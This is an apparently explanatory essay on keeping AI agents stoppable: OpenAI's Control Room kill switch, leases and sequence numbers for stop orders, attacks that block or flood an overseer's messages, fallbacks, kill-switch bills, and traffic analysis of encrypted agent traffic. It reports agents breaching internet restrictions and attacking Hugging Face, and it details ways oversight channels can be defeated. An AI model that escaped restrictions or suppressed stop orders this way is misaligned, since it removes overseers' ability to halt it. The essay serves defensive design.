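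The 35 seconds are a maximum. OpenAI's definition, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, measures the time from when Control Room receives an instruction to when the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that the system needs to handle the volume of requests. A job can keep using a cached permission for a limited time after Control Room withdraws it.

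OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If it removed the cache, even a brief loss of connection between an engine and Control Room would halt work, for the same reason that a very short lease causes false stops. Control Room's fail-closed mode was active for all research on frontier models in November, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

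The limit covers only model output, which is one part of what a job does. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the model had already started might therefore continue to act. The time it keeps acting counts toward *a* in the lease formula and could be much longer than 35 seconds.

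Reaching a decision can take even longer. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. At the hospital's rate of spending, a delay of that length would cost 15,000 euros, compared with 58 euros for a 35-second lease.

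Part of the published design also appears to fail open. A job keeps its permission until someone instructs Control Room to end it, so if the monitor crashed or could not reach Control Room, the job would keep running unless another safeguard stopped it. A lease could cover this gap too. The monitor would have to renew each job's permission regularly, and the job would stop if its permission was not renewed.

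The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and nobody has independently verified it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those interventions followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how often the system stops harmless work.

Failing closed also means that anyone who disables Control Room can halt OpenAI's frontier research. A halt would be expensive. In an account of how it secures its research environments, OpenAI reports that meeting stricter security standards after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But research can usually be postponed. Control Room does not cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers, and Raj reports that the company has separate ways to take down the models on those systems. Halting them automatically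 would also interrupt everyone who depends on those models.

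## When leaving out denial of service is dangerous

An attacker gains little by blocking messages if the system stops whenever messages stop arriving and stopping does no harm. In other systems, leaving denial of service out of the threat model can be dangerous. An agent may keep working until it receives a stop order, which an attacker could block. An attacker may also allow the messages that keep the agent running and block only the others. A flood of requests may lead an overseer to let through a harmful one they would otherwise have refused. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely.

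### Revoked certificates that browsers accepted

For many years, web browsers dealt badly with lost stop orders. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to the bank. A thief who steals the matching secret key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, so the authority needs a way to revoke the certificate early. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), dating from 1999, the browser asks the authority whether a certificate is still good and receives a signed answer.

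Most browsers that made this check failed open, with the following result:

1. The thief intercepts a customer's connection, perhaps on a café's wireless network, and presents the bank's certificate, which the authority has already revoked.
2. The browser asks the authority about the certificate.
3. The thief drops the question.
4. The browser waits a few seconds, gives up and opens the thief's page as though it were the bank's.

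The thief can use the stolen key only if he controls part of the customer's connection, and that control also lets him block the revocation check. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, made this argument in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). He compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because they work except during the attack they are meant to stop. Moxie Marlinspike had shown in 2009 that the thief did not need to block any traffic. OCSP lets an authority reply "try later" without signing the reply, so the thief could send that reply himself.

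Browser makers had reasons for failing open. Hotel and airport networks often block everything except their own login page until the guest signs in, so a strict browser could have refused to show the page the guest needed to get online. If a certificate authority's servers went down, strict browsers would also have blocked every site that used its certificates, and anyone able to flood those servers could have caused this on purpose.

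Browsers have since moved towards downloading lists of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker can block the download too, but he has to start before the customer visits the bank and keep blocking it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025 but still publishes lists of revoked certificates. Its main reason was privacy, because each OCSP request told it which site was being visited from a particular internet address. Certificate authorities have also shortened the life of certificates. Let's Encrypt now offers some that last only 160 hours, a little under a week, and under industry rules the maximum life of a web certificate is due to fall from 200 days in March 2026 to 47 days in March 2029.

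A short-lived certificate is a lease, so it expires even if the thief who stole it blocks every message about it. But 160 hours would be far too long for the purchasing agent, which could spend 960,000 euros in that time. The payment service therefore needs a lease of seconds or minutes.

Revoking an agent's authority must also revoke any authority it has delegated. Suppose the purchasing agent has asked a second agent to reorder gloves. If the second agent has its own login at the payment service, ending the first agent's lease may not end the second agent's access. Tsipursky's opinion piece for network operators, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes that every delegated task inherit the limits and expiry time of the original permission. The payment service could enforce the expiry time by issuing the second agent a credential that expires with the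 first agent's lease.

### Blocking one message and passing the rest

A complete blackout is easy to notice, so a careful attacker lets routine traffic through and drops a single message. Ben Smyth and Alfredo Pironti demonstrated this against real web services in *Truncating TLS Connections to Violate Beliefs in Web Applications* (2013). When a user of a shared computer clicked "sign out", the attacker cut off the request that would have ended the session, which was in effect a stop order. The browser still led her to believe that she had signed out, and the next person at that computer could then use her account. The attacker did not need to break the encryption or forge any message.

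A lease alone does not solve this. Suppose the manager learns that a supplier is fraudulent and removes it from the approved list. She wants the agent to keep buying from everyone else, so her phone keeps sending renewals. If the attacker blocks the removal message but lets the renewals through, the agent can keep paying the fraudulent supplier for as long as the lease is renewed.

Sequence numbers help if the renewals carry them too:

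1. The removal is order number 57. From then on, the phone states in every signed renewal that the latest order is number 57.
2. The attacker drops order 57 and passes the next renewal.
3. The payment service has received orders only up to 56. It sees that one is missing and suspends the allowance until the order arrives.
4. If the attacker drops the renewals as well, the lease runs out.

The attacker can no longer block the message he dislikes without also blocking the ones he needs. With a 35-second lease, the fraudulent supplier has at most about 35 seconds left, plus the time that unfinished payments take. The hospital could also include the current spending limit and a fingerprint of the supplier list in every renewal, so that the service could detect exactly what had changed. The drawback is an occasional pause when the network accidentally loses an order.

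Reports travel in the opposite direction. The alarm for late payment lists works because the lists follow a timetable. If each hourly list also carries a number and a running total, a missing list will be apparent when the next one arrives, because the totals will not add up. Without a timetable, an unwanted action can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is trying to hide it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, collects cases from 2026 in which AI developers learned of their agents' actions late. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Nobody has said that an attacker suppressed a report in that case.

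These methods leave several gaps. One is that an alarm has to allow for ordinary delay, so an attacker can delay every message by almost that much without setting it off. If the phone raises an alarm only when an hourly list is more than ten minutes late, the attacker can hold back every list for nine minutes. The most a thief could take before the manager saw the first bad payment would then rise from 6,000 euros to 6,900.

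Sequence numbers also can't reveal a missing message that was never numbered. The sequence has no gap if the agent never raises its question about the unfamiliar bank account, or if malicious software on the phone discards an order before numbering it.

A few deliberate losses are hard to tell from accidental ones. On a network that loses 1% of messages, the hospital expects to lose about 86 of its 8,640 daily renewals, and the total will often vary by about nine in either direction, so ten deliberate losses would not stand out. Interference is easier to detect from the kind of message lost. If the phone sends ten copies of a stop order and receives no acknowledgement, while the renewals sent between those copies all get through, the losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The phone should then stop renewing the lease without waiting for the manager to work out the cause.

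### Flooding the overseer

An attacker can also keep the manager from answering a message in time by sending many others. Suppose the manager can review 30 requests an hour. A genuine request that arrives behind 300 others waits ten hours. If the payment service refuses unanswered requests, the flood delays the hospital's purchasing. If the service instead approves them after an hour, payments go through without review.

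The attacker needs only 30 of the 300 decoys ahead of the harmful request to occupy the manager for the full hour, after which the system approves the request without her seeing it. Changing the order in which she reviews the queue does not help much, as the table shows for one harmful request among 300 decoys.

| Order of review | What the attacker does | Chance that she sees the harmful request within the hour |
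|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Sends the decoys before it | None |
| Newest first | Sends the decoys after it | None |
| Largest sum first | Makes the decoys slightly larger | None |
| Random | Nothing special | About 10% |

A threat model therefore cannot exclude denial of service if the system allows automatic approval, as HEM does for some actions. Refusal by default prevents this attack, but the attacker can still delay genuine purchases, and it does not protect the manager from fatigue.

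OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, gives this problem its own category, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025). In this attack, someone exploits the limits of human attention to get harmful actions past a reviewer. OWASP suggests automating low-risk decisions and giving people the high-risk ones first. That is sensible, but whoever controls the risk rating then decides which actions people review and in what order. At the hospital, the payment service should compute the rating from facts it can check, such as whether the account is new, and ignore the agent's claims of urgency.

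Coding agents provide some evidence of how people respond to frequent requests. These agents write and run software on a programmer's computer, and many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so an attentive programmer might approve 93% as well. Measuring attention would require mixing known harmful requests into the stream and counting how many people refused. Still, approving requests this often could become a habit, and Anthropic cited the figure in explaining why it wanted fewer prompts. It had earlier reported that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer cut the number of prompts by 84% in its own use.

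Attacks on login prompts show more directly that repeated requests can wear people down. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone whenever somebody enters her password, and she taps to approve. A thief who has the password can keep trying until she gives in. Uber reported in September 2022 that an attacker had repeatedly tried to log in as one of its contractors, who at first did not approve the requests but eventually accepted one. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, so a thief with the passwords of 1,000 employees could expect about ten to approve his first request.

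The standard remedy is *number matching*, in which the login screen displays a number that the employee has to type into her phone. If a thief is logging in from somewhere else, she can't see the number, so she can no longer let him in just by tapping her phone when she's tired. Microsoft made this compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023. The thief can still phone her, pose as the IT department and read out the number, but he now has to persuade her to type it in.

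Number matching would not work the same way for the purchasing agent. It separates logins the employee started from logins she did not, but the manager starts none of the agent's requests. If the agent displayed a number, it would display one for the decoys too. The manager needs to match the payment against something the agent did not produce, as accountants do when they compare an invoice with the original order and the record of delivery. The wards could enter their orders in a system the agent cannot edit, and the payment service could refuse any request without a matching order before it reached her phone, so most decoys would take none of her time.

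A single cap on waiting requests would let the attacker fill the queue and shut everyone else out, so separate caps work better. If each established supplier could have two requests waiting and all new suppliers together could have five, a stranger who sent 300 invoices would take up at most ten minutes of the manager's time.

### When halting the agent is itself harmful

Refusals, leases and caps all depend on the hospital being able to wait, but a ward short of ventilator filters cannot. An attacker who wants to hurt the hospital rather than rob it could block the channel to cause that delay.

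Operators of unmanned aircraft face a clearer case of the same difficulty, because an aircraft that stops its engines when it loses contact will crash. They therefore plan for a *lost link*, the loss of the radio connection between the aircraft and its remote pilot, by programming a procedure into the aircraft before take-off. Typically the aircraft continues or circles for a set time in case the link returns, then flies a planned route to a chosen place and lands. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to air traffic controllers ties the procedure to the flight plan. The aircraft can also broadcast the code 7400 to tell controllers that it has lost its link, so that they can keep other traffic out of its way.

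Such a fallback has several features worth copying. A person chose it in advance, under no pressure, and it needs no further message. It allows the aircraft to do much less than in normal flight, since it does not continue its survey or look for a better route home. Other people also know what the aircraft will do.

Some automated insulin pumps work on the same principle. They adjust a patient's dose using readings from a glucose sensor, and if the readings stop, they return to a background rate that a clinician set beforehand. Cutting off insulin altogether could be dangerous, and so could continuing to adjust the dose without readings.

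For the hospital, the fallback could be a short list of essential goods. When the lease expires, the agent would still lose its allowance, but the payment service would itself continue a few standing orders for fixed quantities from established suppliers at agreed prices, up to 3,000 euros a day. An attacker who blocked the channel would put at most that amount at risk each day, compared with 144,000 euros under the ordinary allowance, and the money could go only to suppliers the hospital already uses. The payment service needs no language model to place these orders. This fits the advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, that organisations should consider other, possibly less risky, solutions for repetitive tasks.

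The designer has to assume that an attacker will trigger the fallback on purpose. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 drone that had come down there. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's link, which made it head for home, and then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the cause remains publicly unsettled. The method the engineer described applies to any fallback that relies on information an attacker can falsify. If the hospital's standing orders took their prices or account numbers from incoming invoices, a fraudster could block the channel and then send a false invoice. The payment service should use only values it stored before the link failed.

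Halting an agent can also do harm by leaving a task half finished. *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, reports that the security company Check Point sees a kill switch as a last resort because it interrupts useful work, such as moving a company's data to a new system, partway through. Check Point also warns that safeguards that interrupt too readily encourage users to get around them. It prefers to check each planned action against the original task, block dangerous actions and offer the agent a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguard. Check Point sells security products, and these were research experiments rather than product tests.

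When one invoice looks wrong, the hospital is better off refusing that single action than halting the agent completely. But when nobody knows what the agent is doing, the hospital needs a complete halt, so it should define points where the agent can stop without leaving tasks half-finished. Combining a new order and the cancellation of the old one into a single action, which already protects against selective blocking, would also ensure that a halt leaves one of the two orders in place.

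### Official advice on emergency stops

Government bodies paid much more attention to emergency stops after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits. In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In an August statement on the incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and clear plans, and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

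The centre followed this with interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The central requirement, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that the operator should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt autonomous activity immediately once somebody detects or reports an incident. The news site DIGIT reports that, under the advice, an agent's instructions should also make clear when it must stop and seek approval, but operators should combine these instructions with technical controls.

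A stop order that an attacker can delay for a day does not meet the standard of "immediately", so an operator who follows this advice can hardly exclude denial of service for stop orders without another safeguard, such as a lease. For an agent with no safe stopped state, the sensible reading is that the operator must be able to end the agent's discretion at once and switch to the planned fallback.

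On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies advise developers to build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. They also recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Automation matters because agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants in an earlier NIST workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

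The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, for failures of their controls, and for outages of or tampering with the systems that monitor agents. Before restarting an agent, they should check that shutdown mechanisms and other safeguards work. A policy for monitor outages is particularly useful against blocked messages, because an attacker gains nothing by blocking a monitor's messages if the developer halts the agent whenever its monitor stops reporting.

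These practices are not complete advice for the hospital. NIST, NSA and CISA address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited human supervision, and say only that they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it would exclude a payment the purchasing agent made to a fraudster because of text planted in an invoice. The hospital would need to stop the agent just as quickly in that case. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive criticises both the limited audience and the limited definition.

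### The kill-switch bills

A bill in the United States would go further than voluntary advice. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), its main provision would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

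The bill would cover few companies. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company earned at least $500 million a year from them. The hospital would have no duties under it, though the company that supplies its model might. Covered companies would have to be able to refuse new requests to a model, restrict users, reduce its computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut it down. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system, a planned fallback much like the one an unmanned aircraft carries.

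The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after certain incidents. These include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring. An agent that suppressed its own stop order could trigger government intervention before it caused any measurable loss. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might start by restricting access.

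The government would order the company to act rather than operate the switch itself. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so. The last part of the route would therefore be the company's own oversight channel, with any weaknesses it has.

The bill had not become law by late October, when IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* described it as one of two proposals. The other, a Senate bill announced in September, calls for an "emergency button". IT Brew also raises practical objections. A shutdown could disrupt critical services that depend on the model, and when a company has built a model into its business software, it may be unclear whether the company or its supplier has the authority to stop it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to include protections on AI,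 particularly on reporting incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes an executive at the identity company Okta who called for kill switches to be considered for that bill.

If a company cannot or will not stop its system, the government might consider cutting the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. Officials would first have to find the hardware running the system. Even then, on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost grid power in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best, and they criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

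### What it costs to get a message through

A hospital that cannot exclude denial of service has four main safeguards to choose from, and they work against different attacks.

*Separate paths*, such as the mobile network and a fixed telephone line, make a stop order harder to block only if the attacker has to defeat each one individually. An app and a text message on the same phone depend on the same battery and mobile operator, and the same malware could block both. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Security Magazine that recent incident guidance usefully advises organisations to assume their main communication channels may fail, and to set up and test alternatives beforehand.

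A second path also gives attackers another place to send forged orders. The hospital can limit this risk by using the telephone line only to stop the agent. A caller who knows a short code could halt it, but restarting it would require a signed order from the manager's phone. If a fraudster guesses or steals the code and uses it, purchasing pauses until someone restarts the agent. The line should be automatic, because staffing a telephone at all hours takes at least four or five full-time employees.

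With *reserved capacity*, the hospital sets aside resources that ordinary traffic cannot use. The payment service might keep part of its connection and processing time for stop orders. The manager might keep six of her 30 hourly reviews for urgent medical supplies, with the ward, not the agent, deciding what is urgent. This protects important messages from a flood but not from an attacker who drops them. If no urgent requests arrive, a fifth of her reviewing time goes unused unless she spends it on other requests.

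*Rate limits* take few resources to run, and they cap how much of anyone's time a flood of messages can take up. They can also block a legitimate sender, as HEM's limit on an agent's questions can. If the limit covered stop orders too, an attacker could use it to block the manager's. The payment service should therefore limit each supplier separately and exempt valid stop orders, which are quick to carry out.

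*Refusal by default* costs almost nothing to set up and works however the attacker interferes with the messages. Its drawbacks for the hospital are late deliveries, manual work and the need to plan a fallback for essential goods.

| Safeguard | Blocked stop order | Flood of approval requests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate paths | Helps if the attacker controls only one path | Little help, since the same person reads both | Second connection, and another entrance to protect |
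| Reserved capacity | No help | Keeps room for urgent requests | Idle capacity |
| Rate limits | No help | Shortens the queue | Some genuine requests wait |
| Refusal by default | Works if authority is a lease | Prevents approval by neglect | Work stops when the channel fails |

The hospital should begin with refusal by default, since the other three depend on a message getting through or on somebody having time to read it. Rate limits come next because they cost little. A stop-only telephone line is worth adding if the hospital chooses a long lease to avoid false stops. With a five-minute lease, up to 500 euros is at risk each time the manager tries to stop the agent, and a call that gets through reduces that to what the agent spends while she dials.

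## What encrypted traffic reveals

An attacker who wants to block only a stop order must first identify which message contains it. Encryption hides the text of the manager's messages but not the outward pattern used in traffic analysis. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, observes that communication between agents also exposes this pattern, even when the content is perfectly encrypted. An attacker who only watches the traffic may also benefit, for example by learning that the hospital has become suspicious of his invoices.

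Length stays visible because Transport Layer Security (TLS), the web's standard encryption protocol, usually produces a ciphertext as long as the original message plus a constant. "Approved" is one letter longer than "refused", so if nothing else in the manager's answer varies in length, an eavesdropper can tell her decision from a one-byte difference. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) attributes this to the size and timing information that TLS inherently reveals, not to a weakness in the cryptography.

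### From packets to a guess

The differences are usually less clean than a single byte, so the observer needs statistics. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, set out the usual method. Against the hospital it might run as follows:

1. The observer collects examples whose meaning he knows. If the payment service sells its approval app to other firms, he can open an account, approve some payments, refuse others and record the encrypted traffic from his own phone.
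2. He cuts the recording into separate events and turns each into numbers, such as the count of packets, the gaps between them and the size of each burst (a run of packets in one direction).
3. He trains a classifier, a program that learns which numbers go with which label.
4. He records the hospital's traffic, computes the same numbers and lets the classifier choose the likeliest label.

He needs no access to the hospital's systems for any of this, but his examples must resemble the hospital's traffic. Many experiments are *closed-world*, meaning that every test event is of a type the classifier has learned. A real observer would also see kinds of events he had never recorded.

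### Reading a streamed answer

The best-known attacks on language models target chatbots. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services have sent each token as soon as it was ready. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found in *What Was Your Prompt?* that the size of each encrypted packet then reveals the length of a token. They trained a language model to turn sequences of these lengths into plausible sentences. On traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, they accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. Several providers responded by padding their traffic or sending tokens in groups, and according to *SkillWatermark* (2026) the attack no longer works under current conditions.

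McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft attempted an easier task. Their classifier only has to decide whether a conversation is about one chosen topic, which can be possible even when tokens are sent in groups. They chose the legality of money laundering and generated 100 ways of asking about it. They sent each wording 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes of the encrypted response packets and the time between them. They held back 20 of the 100 wordings from training to test the classifiers.

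They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. *Recall* is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% here because the two kinds of conversation were almost equally common. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%, and the lowest score was 71.2%.

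In real surveillance the topic would be much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. The projected precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of them. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes this as "no false alarms", but cautions that the figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of the test data.

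McDonald and Bar Or do not report a plain false-alarm rate, but their figures suggest one. For four models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,350 unrelated questions, roughly a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce exactly that drop. So "100%" probably means no false alarms in a test of about that size. If the true rate were one in 2,350, such a test would still produce no false alarms more than a third of the time, even though only about one alarm in ten would be right in practice. The absence of false alarms for so many models is decent evidence that the attack works, but it can't establish a precision of 100%.

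The two researchers began warning providers in June 2025 and collected their main results before any provider had fixed the problem. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar.

On one model hosted by Microsoft, the added text lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. A high score is compatible with that view because it comes from a test in which targets are common. Another model in the study scored 90.1%, but its projected precision was only about 1% with one target among 10,000 other conversations. *NetEcho* (2025), however, examines seven deployments, finds their defences ineffective and reports an average success rate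 of 95% at recovering both prompts and answers. Some of the fixes were only just in place when it appeared in October, so it does not settle how well the newest ones work.

### Recognising agents and their tools

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's because the agent pauses to use tools. When an agent makes an image, for instance, its traffic typically starts with a text description, pauses, and ends in a large burst. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well such patterns identify an agent. They used automated browsers on three cloud machines to interact with 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, then trained a classifier on part of the resulting 7,311 traffic recordings.

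The classifier recognised the agent from its encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 out of a possible 1. The score fell only to 0.848 when the test included agents it had not been trained on. It also distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as analysing a document or calling an outside service, with 94.1% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues then guessed people's occupations from the agents they used. For 69.1% of 49 volunteers, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses out of 12, against 25% by chance. But they relied on the volunteers' own reports of which agents they used and did not test this step on the volunteers' actual traffic.

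In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run on the user's side, as the purchasing agent does. They recorded 3,114 runs of 20 tasks and matched the traffic to logs of the agents' tool calls. Some tools were easy to tell apart. When the coding agent Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic goes to the model's provider, which does the searching. When it fetches a page, the observer also sees a lookup of the site's address and a download.

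They then used 13 existing methods to pick out runs in which the agent was doing something malicious. Every method was more than 90% accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been right 90.4% of the time. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The best method for telling five broad types of work apart was right 72.7% of the time. When identifying individual steps, the methods did worst on rare steps and on steps that resembled each other, so stop orders, which are rare, may be harder for an eavesdropper to recognize.

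Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as coding and contract analysis. From a single agent's traffic, they could identify the team's task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised, against 10% by chance. With up to four agents visible, this rose to between 84% and 86%. But a classifier trained on one form of organisation and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time. Dangol found a similar limit. He could identify the type of task at six times the rate of chance, even from a workflow's opening, but not for workflow shapes missing from the training data. Where recognition worked, it was fast enough for an attacker to exploit. In a test system, an attacker who saw only the opening of a workflow took a competing action first in nearly every contested round.

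An agent's destinations can reveal as much as its timing. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) report that research agents visit 70 to 140 web domains per query. Using only the addresses and times of those visits, they recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by a measure they devised. If the purchasing agent compares prices on suppliers' websites, the hospital's internet provider could see which suppliers the hospital is considering before it orders anything.

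Most of these figures come from laboratory traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, and Zhang and colleagues, used live commercial services but sent the queries themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues ran one small model on their own server for all the agent teams and recorded the traffic there, so it never crossed a busy network. They also assumed that the attacker knows when each interaction begins and ends. On a real phone, several apps send traffic at once, so an observer would probably do worse than in the laboratory, but could make up some of the difference by collecting more examples.

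### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of target events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. If one event in 1,000 is a target, a million events include 1,000 targets, and the classifier catches 950 of them. The other 999,000 events cause 999 false alarms. So 950 of its 1,949 alarms are correct, or about 49%.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

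*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *r* is the recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of events that are targets. The table applies this to the imaginary classifier and to the rates that Li and colleagues measured for Deep Fingerprinting. The second column of results is rough, since two false alarms are not many to estimate a rate from.

| Targets among all events | Alarms that are right, with 95% recall and 0.1% false alarms | Alarms that are right, with 85% recall and 1.1% false alarms |
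|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.8% |

If the manager at the hospital sends one stop order a month, it is a single message among about 259,200 lease renewals. Even the better classifier would raise about 259 false alarms for each stop order, so fewer than 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Approval requests are far more common. If one exchange in ten between the phone and the payment service concerned an approval, nearly every alarm would be correct.

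An observer can also combine several signs. With the better classifier, each alarm multiplies the odds that the event is a target by 950. If one event in 1,000 is a target, the first alarm brings the odds to about even, and a second, independent one brings them to about 900 to 1. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused one false alarm is likely to cause another.

How much precision the attacker needs depends on how much a false alarm harms him. A fraudster who abandons his scheme at every alarm can tolerate few false ones, but an attacker who drops every message that looks like a stop order can tolerate many. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, he would mistakenly drop about nine renewals a day, too few to stand out from ordinary losses. Repeating the stop order does not help much, because the copies are all the same length, so a classifier that recognises one will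 probably recognise the rest. The phone can still detect the attack, because he drops every copy but lets the renewals through.

### What the hospital's traffic could reveal

None of these experiments tried to recognise an overseer's approvals or stop orders. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that the metadata of streamed messages could reveal what agents are doing and how they make decisions, but it reports no measurements of this. The hospital therefore has to reason from results on chat and tool traffic.

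| What an outsider could learn | What he would see | Closest measurement | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's working hours | Times of her approvals and shift confirmations | None for overseers | All of it, though he needs only a clock |
| The kind of action awaiting approval | Length of the request and the agent's activity just before it | Agents' behaviour and task types, mostly in laboratory traffic | That approval requests differ as clearly |
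| An incident in progress | Unusual volume or unusual hours | Malicious agent runs, with 1.1% false alarms for one method | That the overseers' response has a recognisable pattern |
| A stop order just sent | An extra message, then no more renewals | None | All of it |

The content of encrypted oversight messages may be easier to infer than that of encrypted chat. An approval app sends a few kinds of message in fixed formats, and each kind may have its own length, whereas a chatbot's answers vary widely. But oversight messages are also short and infrequent, so an observer has less data to analyze.

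Working hours are the easiest to infer. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of someone who watches a person's encrypted chat messages and gradually works out when she sleeps. At the hospital, an observer could measure the gap between each request to the manager's phone and her answer. If the gap shrinks from 45 seconds in the morning to three seconds by late afternoon, that suggests she checks requests less carefully later in the day, and a fraudster could send his invoice then.

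The kind of action is harder to infer. Since small payments need no approval, an observer who knows the hospital's rules can infer from any approval request that the agent wants to spend more than its allowance. If the observer saw the agent visit a syringe supplier's website a minute earlier, he can guess what it wants to buy, and a rival could make a competing offer before the manager answers. To learn more from the request itself, he would need recordings of similar requests.

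An observer can easily mistake a busy day for an incident, since a burst of messages at night may only mean that an urgent delivery has gone wrong. He would have better grounds for suspecting an incident if he also saw the hospital's machines contact its bank and an outside security firm.

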